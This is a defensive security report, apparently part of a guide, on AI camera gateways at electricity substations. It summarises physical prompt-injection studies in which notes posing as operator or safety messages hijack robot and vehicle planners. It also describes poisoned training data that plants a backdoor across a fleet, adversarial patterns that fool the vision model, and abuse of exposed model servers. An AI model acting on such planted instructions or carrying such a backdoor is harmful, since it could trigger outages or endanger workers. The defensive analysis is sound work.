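In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with a robot arm, some plastic fruit and vegetables, and three coloured baskets. They asked three models to plan how to put a piece of fruit in the correct basket. Each photograph contained one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless greeting. They ran 5,670 trials without defences, using three table layouts, three versions of the command and ten repetitions. They scored only the plans, so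 the robot never moved.

The misleading notes succeeded in 27 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless greeting never caused the wrong action. Notes that looked like ordinary labels had no effect, while notes presented as coming from an operator, a safety system or another authority succeeded in 57 to 80 per cent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. Gemini's failure rate rose to 41.2 per cent when the command included the full sorting rule, partly because some notes worked by replacing that rule.

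In almost every successful attack, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. GPT-4o mentioned it in 35.1 per cent of trials and obeyed it in 76.7 per cent of those, while Gemini mentioned it more often but obeyed it less often. This affects which defence works best. The table shows the attack success rate under each defence.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
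| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| A second, separate check of the plan by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Software that covers all text before the model sees the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text stopped every attack, but a robot that has to read medicine labels or shelf numbers can't use this defence. The tests also didn't include notes designed to evade the defences, such as lettering that the text detector misses but the model can still read.

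Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker who doesn't know what the user has asked and can't query the system. They tested ten models in two simulators on question answering, task planning and navigation. The attacks' success rates mostly exceeded 70 per cent and reached 98 per cent. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, against which attacks succeeded in only 16 to 35 per cent of cases, perhaps because it was worse at reading text in images.

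Ling and colleagues then put printed instructions in the path of a small unmanned vehicle that six of the models navigated in turn. The attack's success rate ranged from 80 to 98 per cent. It worked in 81 to 99 per cent of tests at one metre, but in only 5 to 36 per cent at five metres. Larger lettering would extend the range. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen word appeared in the model's answer, which is easier to achieve than making a vehicle do something dangerous.

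They also compared four defences. One told the model to ignore all text in its surroundings, and a looser version told it to ignore only irrelevant or harmful text. Another covered all the text, and its looser version covered only certain keywords. All four reduced the attacks' success rate, and covering all the text worked best. Each looser version let more attacks through than its strict counterpart because the attacks didn't need suspicious words.

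The models in both studies are well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date. But a gateway can't run the best models, and a small local model may not resist malicious instructions as well as a large one in a data centre.

In the example gateways, the vision model produces only positions and confidence scores, so a note on the fence can't reach the language model as text. The company would lose this protection if it replaced the two models with a single vision-language model. Malicious text can still reach the language model through work orders and crews' messages. The company can reduce the risk from work orders by converting each one into fixed fields, such as site, date and a task code from a list, and keeping the free text away from any model that can request an action. This is harder to do with messages, because the company uses a language model specifically to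 handle their free text.

### The mediator

Microsoft advises developers to assume that prompt injection will happen. A signature on a work order proves who sent it, but a contractor's account can send a malicious order with a valid signature. Microsoft says that "Model output should recommend actions, not authorize them," so it calls for a mediator, which is ordinary software outside the model that applies fixed rules to everything the model proposes.

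The mediator accepts only actions on a list, restricts their arguments (the details of an action, such as which breaker to open), limits how often actions can happen, and releases a credential only for an approved request. The model never holds the credential, so an attacker can't get it from the model. The mediator applies the same checks whatever caused the bad request, including a backdoor that testing missed.

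A second language model that checks the first isn't a mediator in this sense, because the same text may fool both. The second check that Samarakoon and colleagues tested considerably reduced successful attacks, but some still got through on two of the three models. A check of this kind can supplement fixed rules but shouldn't replace them.

If the mediator runs entirely on the gateway, an attacker who takes over the gateway's operating system can bypass it. The company should therefore divide the mediator's rules among the gateway, the substation's controller and the control room.

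### Rules for the breaker request

The table gives a possible set of rules for the example fleet.

| Subject | Rule | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The only permitted action is a request to open a breaker. Requests to close one or change a setting always fail. | Gateway and controller |
| Arguments | The request must name one of the two breakers that feed the equipment in the camera's view. | Gateway and controller |
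| Evidence | The vision model must have found a person in the marked danger zone in at least 8 of 10 images over two seconds. | Gateway |
| Credential | Only the mediator's process can use the signing key in the TPM. The gateway must also have a valid attestation result. | Gateway and controller |
| Site limit | One opening in 24 hours. | Controller |
| Fleet limit | Three openings in 24 hours, then none until a manager resets the limit. | Control room |
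| Approval | An operator looks at the live image and confirms. If the link is down, a light beam across the equipment bay must be broken instead. | Control room or controller |

The mediator has to read the evidence directly from the vision program, because the language model could report something the program didn't detect. The controller should store its count for the site limit in non-volatile memory, or an attacker could reset the count by restarting the equipment.

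Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a work order that causes the language model to send requests to open 40 breakers. The gateway rejects 38 because they aren't on its list and the other two because the camera shows nobody in the danger zone. The attack leaves 40 log entries but causes no outage. If the attacker also sends an accomplice to stand near the equipment, one breaker may open, cutting off power to 1,500 customers.

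The fleet limit reduces the damage from the malicious update described earlier, which makes 200 gateways send false requests. A limit at each site wouldn't help much, because one opening at each of the 200 sites would still leave 300,000 customers without power. With the fleet limit, 4,500 customers would lose power, even if the operators approve every request they see. The limit can't cover disconnected sites, so those sites have to rely on the light beam.

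Under these rules, fixed software could send the request without a language model, because the vision model supplies the evidence and the mediator checks it. Giving the language model a veto would make matters worse, since an instruction hidden in a message could then suppress a genuine request. The better design is to have the language model write the report for the control room and remove it from the breaker's control path. If the company keeps it there for some other reason, the rules still limit the damage.

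### The principles for AI in operational technology

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies sets out four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Staff should learn how AI fails, check its output against other sensors and keep the skills to run the equipment by hand.
2. **Consider whether to use it.** The operator should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. If AI is the better choice, data should flow out of the equipment's network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent way in.
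3. **Establish governance and testing.** Each person involved needs a clear role. Tests should begin on separate equipment, and the operator should set thresholds below which the site returns to non-AI systems.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** People should take part in critical decisions, and safety procedures should cover the new ways in which the system can fail.

The principles are advisory and leave the operator to set the numbers. For a gateway, the company might have an employee walk through the danger zone 20 times a year. If the vision model missed the person more than once, or if the gateway sent two false breaker requests in a month, the company would disable the gateway's breaker function and have it only send alerts until someone had corrected the fault.

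CISA also advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. If each of 2,000 gateways sends one false breaker request every two years, operators receive 1,000 false requests a year. If five people a year are really in danger, only about one request in 200 is genuine, and an operator who has rejected the last 150 may reject the next one without checking it. Reducing false requests therefore improves safety as well as convenience.

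### Interlocks, fail-safe states and override

Microsoft says dangerous or irreversible actions need independent approval, an interlock or fail-safe behaviour in addition to the mediator. An interlock prevents a dangerous operation whatever the software requests. For example, a mechanical link can stop anyone from connecting a live line to earth. The interlock should share no sensor, software, network or password with the AI, so that an attacker who takes over one can't use it to disable the other.

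A fail-safe state is the condition equipment enters when something goes wrong. A robot arm usually stops, but a breaker has no state that is safe for everyone. Opening it may cut power to a patient's breathing machine at home, while leaving it closed may kill someone touching the equipment. The company should choose a fail-safe state for each kind of failure. If a gateway loses power or crashes, the breaker should stay as it is and the controller should warn the control room, because a crash is not evidence that anyone is in danger.

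Operators need to be able to open a breaker when the AI has missed someone, and to block the AI's requests when they are wrong. They can open the breaker through the control room's separate connection. To block requests, each site should have a physical switch that disconnects the gateway from the breaker controls but leaves the camera and siren running. CISA warns that people who rely on AI lose the skill to work without it, so the company should practise both procedures, for example twice a year with the AI switched off.

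### What fixed rules cannot judge

Microsoft acknowledges that a mediator can't tell whether every permitted action is wise. In the robot experiment, all three baskets were legitimate destinations, so a mediator that checked only whether the robot had chosen a known basket would have let through nearly every successful attack. Likewise, the instructions for the vehicle in Ling and colleagues' tests listed only six actions, but one of them was stopping, which is enough for an attacker who wants to block a road.

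Rules can take more of the situation into account. The substation controller could refuse to open a breaker while the neighbouring line is out of service, because the remaining line might overload. Each added rule catches another mistake, but it may also block an action needed in an emergency that its writer didn't foresee, and someone has to keep it up to date as the network changes.

Whether this is manageable depends on how much the device can do. The gateways have one dangerous action with two possible arguments, so engineers can examine every case. A household robot may have hundreds of actions whose safety depends on who is nearby and what it is holding. No list will cover every situation, but physical limits such as a cap on an arm's speed and force still reduce the harm from any bad instruction, including those nobody anticipated. Beyond that, the developer has to rely on the model's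 own judgement and accept more risk.

### When a person is too slow

Human approval can come too late because, as CISA warns, problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check the image and confirm, a person walking towards live equipment from 20 metres away will reach it before the operator responds.

The company could make the breaker open automatically if nobody responds within ten seconds. At the assumed rate of false requests, and with no operator responding, this would cause 1,000 needless outages a year. If each cut off 1,500 customers for half an hour, the total would be 750,000 customer-hours, more than the malicious update was expected to cause. An attacker could also exploit the timeout by keeping the operators busy. Unanswered requests should therefore expire, at least until the company has greatly reduced the number of false ones.

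Some actions don't need approval. The siren and a spoken warning can start at the first detection, since a false alarm does little harm, and they may stop the person sooner than an operator could.

Where a few seconds decide whether someone dies, neither the model nor the operator should be the main safeguard. A light beam or a switch on the gate can cut the power directly when someone enters the bay. This device should not depend on the camera to confirm that a person is there, because a patterned shirt could fool the model and leave the power on. Animals will sometimes trip the device, so the company should install it only in bays where it can tolerate occasional false trips.

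## Protecting connections, monitoring devices and responding to incidents

The substation controller must identify which gateway sent a breaker request before it can apply its rules. The electricity company also has to notice when a gateway goes wrong and know how to respond. Most of this is conventional network security, but the company has more to monitor and restore because it uses AI models.

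### Zero trust in a substation

Under zero trust, every device and user must prove its identity, even inside the network, and receives only the access its job requires. Designers assume that an attacker has already broken in somewhere. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three US government departments, warns against applying office security methods unchanged to industrial equipment, where a failed login can interrupt a physical process.

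An ordinary encrypted web connection proves only the server's identity. Mutual authentication makes both ends prove theirs:

1. The gateway contacts the control room's server. The server sends its certificate, a file that links its name to a public key and carries the signature of an authority the gateway trusts.
2. The server signs data from this particular connection with its private key. The gateway checks both signatures, so an impostor with a copied certificate fails.
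3. The gateway sends its own certificate and signs the connection data with a key in its TPM.
4. The server checks the gateway's identity and looks up what that gateway may do.

Omitting the last step can let an attacker use one compromised device to control others. James (2026), in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, reported that a certificate stolen from one Shark robot vacuum gave full control of others in the same Amazon cloud region, including their live camera feeds. The system lacked a conventional rule restricting each vacuum's certificate to that vacuum. Checking the certificate more carefully would not have helped, because it was genuine. A researcher had reported the flaw in March, but it was still unpatched in July.

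The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends short-lived credentials and, for systems that need more assurance, issuing them only after attestation. If gateways renew their seven-day certificates daily, a gateway with altered software will fail attestation at its next renewal and lose access within a week, even at a site that never receives the list of revoked certificates. A one-day certificate would limit the damage further, but a long network failure would then lock out healthy gateways. A gateway whose certificate has expired should still be able to use its permanent device key, but only to apply for a new certificate.

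CISA generally considers signing messages safer than encrypting them on control networks, because equipment can still read an unencrypted message after a certificate expires. But it wants encryption on links that cross outside networks, such as the gateways' mobile connections. The company can treat messages signed under an expired certificate like those from a gateway that fails attestation, by displaying their alerts but refusing their breaker requests.

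### Least privilege and segmentation

Least privilege means giving each device, person and program only the access it needs. The table applies this to one gateway.

| Identity | Permitted | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Send alerts and logs, fetch signed updates | Certificate, seven days |
| Language model's process | Read its own site's work orders and messages, write reports | Local account, no network access |
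| Mediator | Send breaker requests to its own site's controller | TPM key and an attestation result valid for 24 hours |
| Maintenance contractor | Log in to one gateway during a booked visit | Personal account with a second factor, four hours |

The Canadian Centre also wants organisations to look for accounts shared by several people, passwords written into firmware and machine accounts that remain after the machine is gone. CISA recommends routing all remote maintenance through a single hardened server. It also insists on emergency access, so organisations need an account that works when the identity server is down, expires quickly and triggers an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

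Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts traffic between them. If all 2,000 gateways can contact each other, as devices on the Polish grid operator's mobile network could, malware can spread between any of 1,999,000 pairs. If each gateway can contact only the control room, the update server, the logging server and its own substation's controller, the company must protect 8,000 connections, none of them between gateways. The firewall in front of the controller should let through only breaker requests. If the company gives up the breaker function, it can block the connection between gateway and controller entirely.

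Firewalls often don't block connections that a device opens from inside the network. IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) describes how an attacker took over about 14,530 Dahua surveillance cameras in 35 days, most of them in Ukraine and Russia. The attacker got into 12,324 by guessing passwords, 1,923 by bypassing the login and the other 283 through a relay that uses the camera's serial number. eSecurity Planet's *Dahua Cameras Hijacked Through Cloud Access, Even Behind Firewalls* (2026) reports attacks through the manufacturer's cloud service, and The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine Using P2P Access* (2026) reports that the serial numbers were predictable. The electricity company should turn off such services on its cameras and block outgoing connections to any address it has not approved.

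### Exposed AI cameras and model servers

In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* revealed that the surveillance company Flock had left at least 60 of its Condor cameras open to the internet. These cameras track people and can zoom in on faces automatically. They lacked a login, a conventional security control, so anyone could watch live, download 30 days of video, read the logs and change settings. On a substation gateway, the same mistake would let a stranger raise the detection threshold.

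Local language models have a similar problem on a larger scale. Ollama, a popular program for running them, accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but its interface has no login, so anyone can use it if the owner opens it to the internet. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 open servers. On 1,817 servers, the list of models included some loaded from a bare internet address. On 55, the entries contained coded paths to sensitive files such as password files, although this doesn't prove that the attackers obtained them.

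An earlier study, SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, counted 175,108 exposed Ollama servers over 293 days, so its total isn't comparable with Rapid7's one-day count. Over 48 per cent of the servers advertised tool calling, which an intruder could use to make a model run functions or contact other systems. Many servers were in data centres, but 56 per cent were on fixed telecom networks, a group that includes home broadband.

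Attackers find these servers quickly. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, set up 14 decoys and recorded the first malicious request within five hours. About three quarters of all requests only gathered information, for example by listing models or checking versions. The security company Sysdig describes an attacker who found a real server and used its model to run an attack tool, without exploiting any software flaw. The owner should have required a login or kept the server on a private network.

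Comparing installed models with an approved list is an AI-specific check that would have helped owners notice the intrusions. Rapid7 found entries dating from June that this check would have exposed. The list should also cover templates and settings. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a setup in which a web page could plant lasting instructions in a model on the visitor's computer. The page would use DNS rebinding, which switches the address behind a website's name so that the browser sends requests to a local program.

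### Where query limits work

A daily query limit slows the extraction of the transformer-maintenance model, but less so if the attacker has several accounts. A common design also gives each account an allowance of b queries that it can use at once, then refills it at r queries a day. In t days, an attacker with n accounts can make at most this many queries:

n × (b + r × t)

If b is 500, an attacker with 100 accounts can collect 50,000 answers on the first day, however low r is. New accounts should therefore start with a small allowance. Returning "healthy" or "failing" instead of a probability also gives the attacker less information per query.

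None of this stops an attacker who has physical possession of a gateway. At 19.5 milliseconds per image, the vision model can answer 50,000 queries in about 16 minutes. Enforcing the limit inside a TEE would make it harder to remove, but the limit must still allow the one image a second that the gateway has to check. An attacker could collect 50,000 answers at that rate in under 14 hours, so a limit low enough to prevent extraction would also stop the camera from working.

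Query limits belong on servers the company controls. On a gateway, the query count is more useful as an alarm. If the camera supplies one image a second but the model runs 50 times a second, someone else is probably using the model.

### What the gateways should log

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists signals to collect from edge devices. For the gateways, they might look like this:

| Signal | Example | What it can reveal |
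|---|---|---|
| Device condition | Memory use, running programs, case switch | Malware or physical tampering |
| Attestation | Latest result and its time | Altered boot software |
| Hashes | Firmware, weights, templates, threshold | Replaced or edited files |
| Sensor health | Brightness, sharpness, missing images | A covered or dirty lens |
| Inference statistics | Number of runs, delay, confidence scores | Misuse or drift |
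| Decisions | Alerts, breaker requests, operators' replies | False requests |
| Access | Logins, new connections, time offline | Password guessing or a hidden cloud service |

The Canadian Centre also wants devices to sign their logs and store them until the connection returns. Each record should include the hash of the previous one, because an attacker could delete a separately signed record without detection. Every hour, the TPM should sign the latest hash together with a counter that can only increase.

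If an attacker takes over an offline gateway at 15:30 and rewrites the morning's log, the TPM will sign the new version but can't reuse the morning's counter values. The logging server will therefore find a gap in the counter values when the gateway reconnects, but the attacker can still forge any log entries after 15:30.

A 100-byte record for every image adds up to 8.6 megabytes a day per gateway, or about 17 gigabytes a day for the fleet. The company should keep these records on each gateway for 30 days, which takes about 260 megabytes, and send only hourly summaries.

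### Testing for drift

CISA describes two approaches to detecting abnormal behaviour. Specification-based detection checks activity against written rules, such as "a gateway never contacts another gateway". Baseline-based detection compares activity with statistics from normal operation. The learning period has to include every normal condition, because a baseline recorded only in summer will cause false alarms when it first snows.

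Drift is a lasting change in a model's inputs or outputs. One common test for it is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how often values fall into each of several bands:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is a band's share in the baseline and a is its current share. The table shows the test applied to the vision model's confidence scores for the people it detected.

| Confidence | Baseline | This week | Contribution |
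|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 40% | 20% | 0.139 |
| **Total** | | | **0.326** |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The model in this example has become much less confident.

The rule of thumb is unreliable for small samples. If a gateway detects only 30 people a week, chance alone will push its PSI above 0.25 in roughly 6 per cent of weeks. Across 2,000 such gateways, that is over 100 false alarms a week. Before applying the rule, the company should wait until a gateway has a few hundred detections or combine data from similar sites.

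Even real drift usually has an innocent cause, such as fog, winter coats, a dirty lens, a new floodlight or a failing sensor. To narrow down the cause, the gateway can run its model on a set of signed test images. If the outputs match the approved ones, the camera or the scene has probably changed. If every gateway in a valley drifts on the same morning, the weather is the likely cause.

A stable PSI doesn't rule out an attack either. A patterned shirt may fool the model for ten seconds and have almost no effect on the week's statistics. If the company keeps updating its baseline, an attacker can also shift it by changing the inputs slowly, so the company should keep a fixed baseline for comparison.

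### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the company checks each of its 2,000 gateways hourly, and the check wrongly flags a healthy gateway 0.1 per cent of the time. That produces 2,000 × 24 × 0.001 = 48 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, they take 12 hours of staff time a day. If attackers compromise two gateways a year, there are more than 8,700 false alarms for each compromised gateway, and the staff will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

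A second check with the same error rate can help. The table assumes that each check catches 80 per cent of compromises and that the two miss compromises independently.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms a day | Compromises caught |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 48 | 80% |
| Either of two checks | 96 | 96% |
| Both checks, with independent false alarms | 0.05 | 64% |
| Both checks, when the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 9.6 | 64% |

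Requiring both checks to trigger before raising an alarm cuts false alarms to one every three weeks, but only if the checks' errors are independent. Confidence scores pair better with unexpected network connections than with image sharpness, because fog can lower both confidence and sharpness at once. With either pair, the company catches fewer compromises than with a single check, especially those that affect only one signal.

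Staff can rank alarms by consequence without discarding any. The Canadian Centre recommends immediate action for failed integrity checks and dangerous behaviour, and later review of lesser anomalies. If three of the 48 daily alarms involve breaker requests or altered files, staff can spend 15 minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the other 45, which cuts the total from 12 hours to two and a quarter. But a real attack among the lesser alarms may go unnoticed until the next day, and an attacker who knows the ranking will try to trigger only those.

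Checking once a day instead of every hour would cut false alarms to two but could delay detection by up to 24 hours. That delay may be acceptable for slow drift but not for altered files. A hash comparison should produce almost no false alarms anyway, provided the company updates its approved list before each release.

The Canadian Centre suggests that small organisations start with simple rules and quarantine devices automatically. For this fleet, automatic quarantine would be a mistake with any check that raises 48 false alarms a day. If staff needed four hours to clear each alarm, an average of eight substations would have no working camera, and an attacker could increase that number by triggering alarms on purpose. The automatic response should only remove a gateway's permission to request breaker operations.

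### When a model may be compromised

The company needs to know early whether it has one bad gateway or a bad release on all 2,000, and two checks help it find out.

| File hashes | Answers to test images | Likely cause | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | Someone altered the files, or an update failed | This gateway and any others with the same hashes |
| Correct | Wrong | Altered memory, a driver fault or damaged hardware | This gateway, then others with the same driver |
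| Correct | Correct | A changed scene, a manipulated input or a hidden backdoor | The site first, then every gateway with this model |

Malware on the gateway can falsify both results, so staff should repeat the checks on copied files using a separate machine. The response then has six steps:

1. **Isolate the gateway.** The substation controller blocks its breaker requests, and the firewall cuts every connection except those for alerts and evidence. CISA advises deciding in advance who may disconnect equipment and when, because isolating a control system can itself cause an accident.
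2. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the memory before anything else, then the models, templates, settings and logs, and record a hash of each copy. They should not restart the gateway first. The corruption that Horvath and colleagues caused with electromagnetic pulses existed only in memory and vanished when the model reloaded.
3. **Fall back.** The control room tells crews not to rely on the camera and sends a guard if the site needs one. If people are already working near live equipment, this step comes first.
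4. **Revoke credentials.** The company cancels the gateway's certificate and replaces every password or key that the gateway could read. Cornelißen advises doing this from a clean machine.
5. **Restore a known-good version.** Staff reinstall all the software from signed files. Deleting the suspicious model isn't enough, because the intruder may have changed something else. If the current release is at fault, the company has to reissue an older model under a new version number, or rollback protection may reject it.
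6. **Retest.** The restored gateway runs the full set of test images and passes attestation before it rejoins the network. It gets its breaker permission back last, after perhaps two weeks of closer monitoring.

The investigation should also cover the systems the gateway could reach, starting with the substation controller. Some laws set short deadlines for reporting incidents, so the company's lawyers need to know on the first day.

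CISA recommends reviewing response plans at least quarterly and testing them at least once a year. For a test, the company could secretly replace the language model on one gateway with a harmless altered copy and time how long staff take to find it and restore the original. The test would also show whether the backup files still work.

### Retired and stolen devices

Overwriting a gateway's storage is slow and may leave data behind, because flash memory keeps moving data between cells. Cryptographic erasure is faster. If the gateway has always encrypted its storage, destroying the key makes the contents unreadable within seconds. Staff should proceed in this order:

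1. Copy any logs the company has to keep.
2. Revoke the gateway's certificate and remove it from the list of approved devices.
3. Erase the storage key from the TPM and delete any backup copies of it.
4. Try to start the gateway and read its storage, to confirm that neither works.
5. Record the serial number, the date and the name of the person who did the work.

The method fails if someone kept a recovery key or if the gateway stored data before anyone turned on encryption. For highly sensitive data, the Canadian Centre recommends physically destroying the storage. It also advises buyers to require reliable key destruction in the purchase contract, since they can't easily add it later.

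A stolen gateway won't have gone through this procedure, so as soon as the company learns of a theft, it should revoke the gateway's credentials and cancel its SIM card, which could otherwise give the thief access to the private mobile network. It should then search the logs for any use of the gateway's identity after the theft. If the police recover the gateway, the company should examine it but never reinstall it, because the thief may have altered the hardware.

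## Fitting the controls together: a worked example

Few of the controls available to the electricity company work alone. Adversarial training doesn't help if an attacker can replace the trained weights. Signed updates prevent that, but a signed model can still be unsafe. Attestation confirms that a gateway started approved software, but it can't stop the model from acting on misleading text in a work order.

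| Control | What it relies on | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Signed and secret weights | An attacker installs a weaker model or practises on a stolen copy |
| Signed model | Tests of the exact file before signing | All 2,000 gateways accept a backdoor |
| Encrypted weights | Keys in hardware, encrypted memory | A thief copies the key or the running model |
| Attestation | Secure boot, an up-to-date list of gateways | Altered software reports false measurements, or a stolen gateway passes |
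| Mediator | A controller outside the gateway | Malware on the gateway bypasses the rules |
| Monitoring | A separate logging server, staff who respond | An intruder edits the logs, or nobody acts on an alarm |

Some evidence links secrecy to robustness. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* tested attacks on a small network protected by several defences, including adversarial training. The defences gave some protection when the attacker had no copy of the model, but almost none when the attacker had taken the same model from another device. Only retraining with different settings still helped. A gateway's resistance to a patterned shirt therefore depends partly on how well the other 1,999 gateways protect their storage keys.

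Controls can also interfere with each other. Oesch and colleagues discuss rearranging a model's weights each time it starts, to hinder side-channel attacks. For example, in many networks a device can double the weights leading into a neuron and halve those leading out without changing the model's answers. But the hash of the weights no longer matches the approved one, as also happens with learning on the device. The company would have to approve the original model and the rearranging code instead, which Oesch and colleagues consider an unsolved research problem.

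### Three attacks on the fleet

The table shows how each layer affects a stolen gateway, a harmful model update and a misleading sign in front of a camera.

| Layer | Stolen gateway | Harmful update | Misleading sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case switch, encrypted storage | Slows the thief | Misses it | Misses it |
| Secure boot, attestation | Stops altered software from rejoining | Misses it | Misses it |
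| Training and tests before release | Misses it | Detects many backdoors | Slows the attacker |
| Network rules, credentials | Stops further access once revoked | Misses it | Misses it |
| Mediator's automatic rules | Stops requests for other sites' breakers | Limits the damage | Misses it |
| Operator or light beam | Not involved | Stops most false requests | Stops the false request |
| Monitoring | Detects the lost connection | May detect it late | Detects a rejected request |

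A thief steals a gateway from an unstaffed substation at night. Mobile connections often drop out, so staff could easily overlook the loss of contact. If the camera detected a person just before the connection failed, the control room should send a guard at once.

Revoking the gateway's credentials keeps the thief out of the network, but a shirt designed with the stolen weights could still work against the vision model at any other site. The company has to retrain the model and, in the meantime, tell crews not to rely on the cameras.

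The company could limit this damage in advance by running four different versions of the model, so that only 500 gateways share the stolen one. Oesch and colleagues warn that adversarial examples often work on separately trained models too, and call it an open question whether this kind of diversity protects a fleet. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, a method that gives each device a different version cut the success of attacks by 49 per cent on average. The company would have to test and sign four vision models for every release.

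A contractor adds false work orders to the language model's training data. The approved server builds the updated model, and the right people sign it. The integrity controls then help the attacker, because they deliver the same harmful file to every gateway and prevent anyone from altering it.

As Oesch and colleagues point out, this leaves testing of the model's behaviour as the main defence. Since the release tests may miss a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, the company should run the update on 20 gateways for a week, then on 200, and then on the rest. It can also keep sending the gateways test inputs with known answers. A compromised gateway may detect these inputs and return the correct answers, so they should change often and resemble normal work. If these measures fail, the control room's fleet limit still stops the attack after three breakers have opened.

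Someone hangs up a sign with a pattern that the vision model mistakes for a person in the danger zone. Text on the sign can't reach the language model, but the pattern alone is enough to trigger a false request. The gateway's files are intact, its attestation is valid and the false person appears in all ten images, so the request meets every automatic rule. An operator who looks at the image sees a sign and rejects the request. If the link is down, the unbroken light beam blocks the request.

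This attack needs no computer skills if the attacker can get a working pattern from someone else, yet it gets past more of the digital controls than the other two attacks do. The operator and the light beam stop it because neither depends on the vision model.

### Defence in depth in numbers

Suppose an attack has to pass three layers, each of which stops 90 per cent of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 0.1³ = 0.001 of attacks get through, or one in 1,000. Now suppose that a shared fault also disables all three layers 2 per cent of the time:

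0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ = 0.021

About 2.1 per cent of attacks now get through, 21 times as many as before. Adding a fourth layer with the same shared fault would reduce this only to 2.01 per cent, but halving the shared fault would reduce it to 1.1 per cent.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time, all ten fail at once in one in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but in 10 per cent of cases when they always fail together. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable.

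The Polish attacks involved a shared fault of this kind. A wind farm's controller connected to the grid operator through a mobile router. According to CERT Polska, the router met the operator's requirements, but those didn't cover its administration interface. The installer had connected the router to a network segment managed by the farm's central firewall, which the attacker had already taken over.

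### The beta factor

Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers it using the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In the example above, each layer fails 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.8 per cent of the time, so β = 0.02 ÷ 0.118, or 17 per cent.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) applies the standard's formulas to a system that has to shut off a pipeline when the pressure gets too high. It has two valves, either of which is enough. Each valve has 2.1 undetected dangerous failures per million hours, engineers test both once a year (every 8,760 hours), repairs take 120 hours and β is 10 per cent. An undetected failure lasts half the test interval on average, so the main common-cause term is:

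0.1 × 0.0000021 × (8,760 ÷ 2 + 120) = 0.00095

The pair's total probability of failure is 0.00105, so common causes account for about 90 per cent of it. By the same formulas, a single valve would fail about once in 105 emergencies and the pair about once in 950. If the valves shared no causes of failure, the pair would fail about once in 8,200.

Engineers can estimate β from maintenance records, but their estimates have often been too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the type of equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in an industry handbook. The results varied widely between installations, so an average can be wrong for a particular site.

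### Why an attacker makes the estimate harder

Attackers look for faults that several controls share, so their attacks can't be treated like accidental valve failures. Suppose one administrator account can sign updates, change the mediator's rules and silence alarms. An attacker who gets the password can use it in every later attack, so a 2 per cent estimate based on past failures becomes meaningless.

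Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models an attacker who keeps trying to break each layer and can get past it every time after the first success. With n layers, each of which fails with probability p, the average number of failed attempts is:

N = n × (1 − p) ÷ p

For three layers that each stop 90 per cent of attempts, N = 3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 27. An attacker who learned nothing would need about 1,000 attempts. If the company has a 5 per cent chance of detecting each attempt, the attacker has a 25 per cent chance (0.95²⁷) of making 27 attempts without being caught. If the chance of detecting each attempt is 10 per cent, this falls to 6 per cent. But a thief with a stolen gateway can practise on the vision model without risk of detection, so the company should rely on layers outside the gateway to stop that thief.

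Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated it with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. Two vision models trained on similar pictures may likewise miss the same person.

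Estimates can be badly wrong even without an attacker. After an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, far more helium escaped than in the worst credible accident considered in an earlier risk analysis (Sakharov, 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*).

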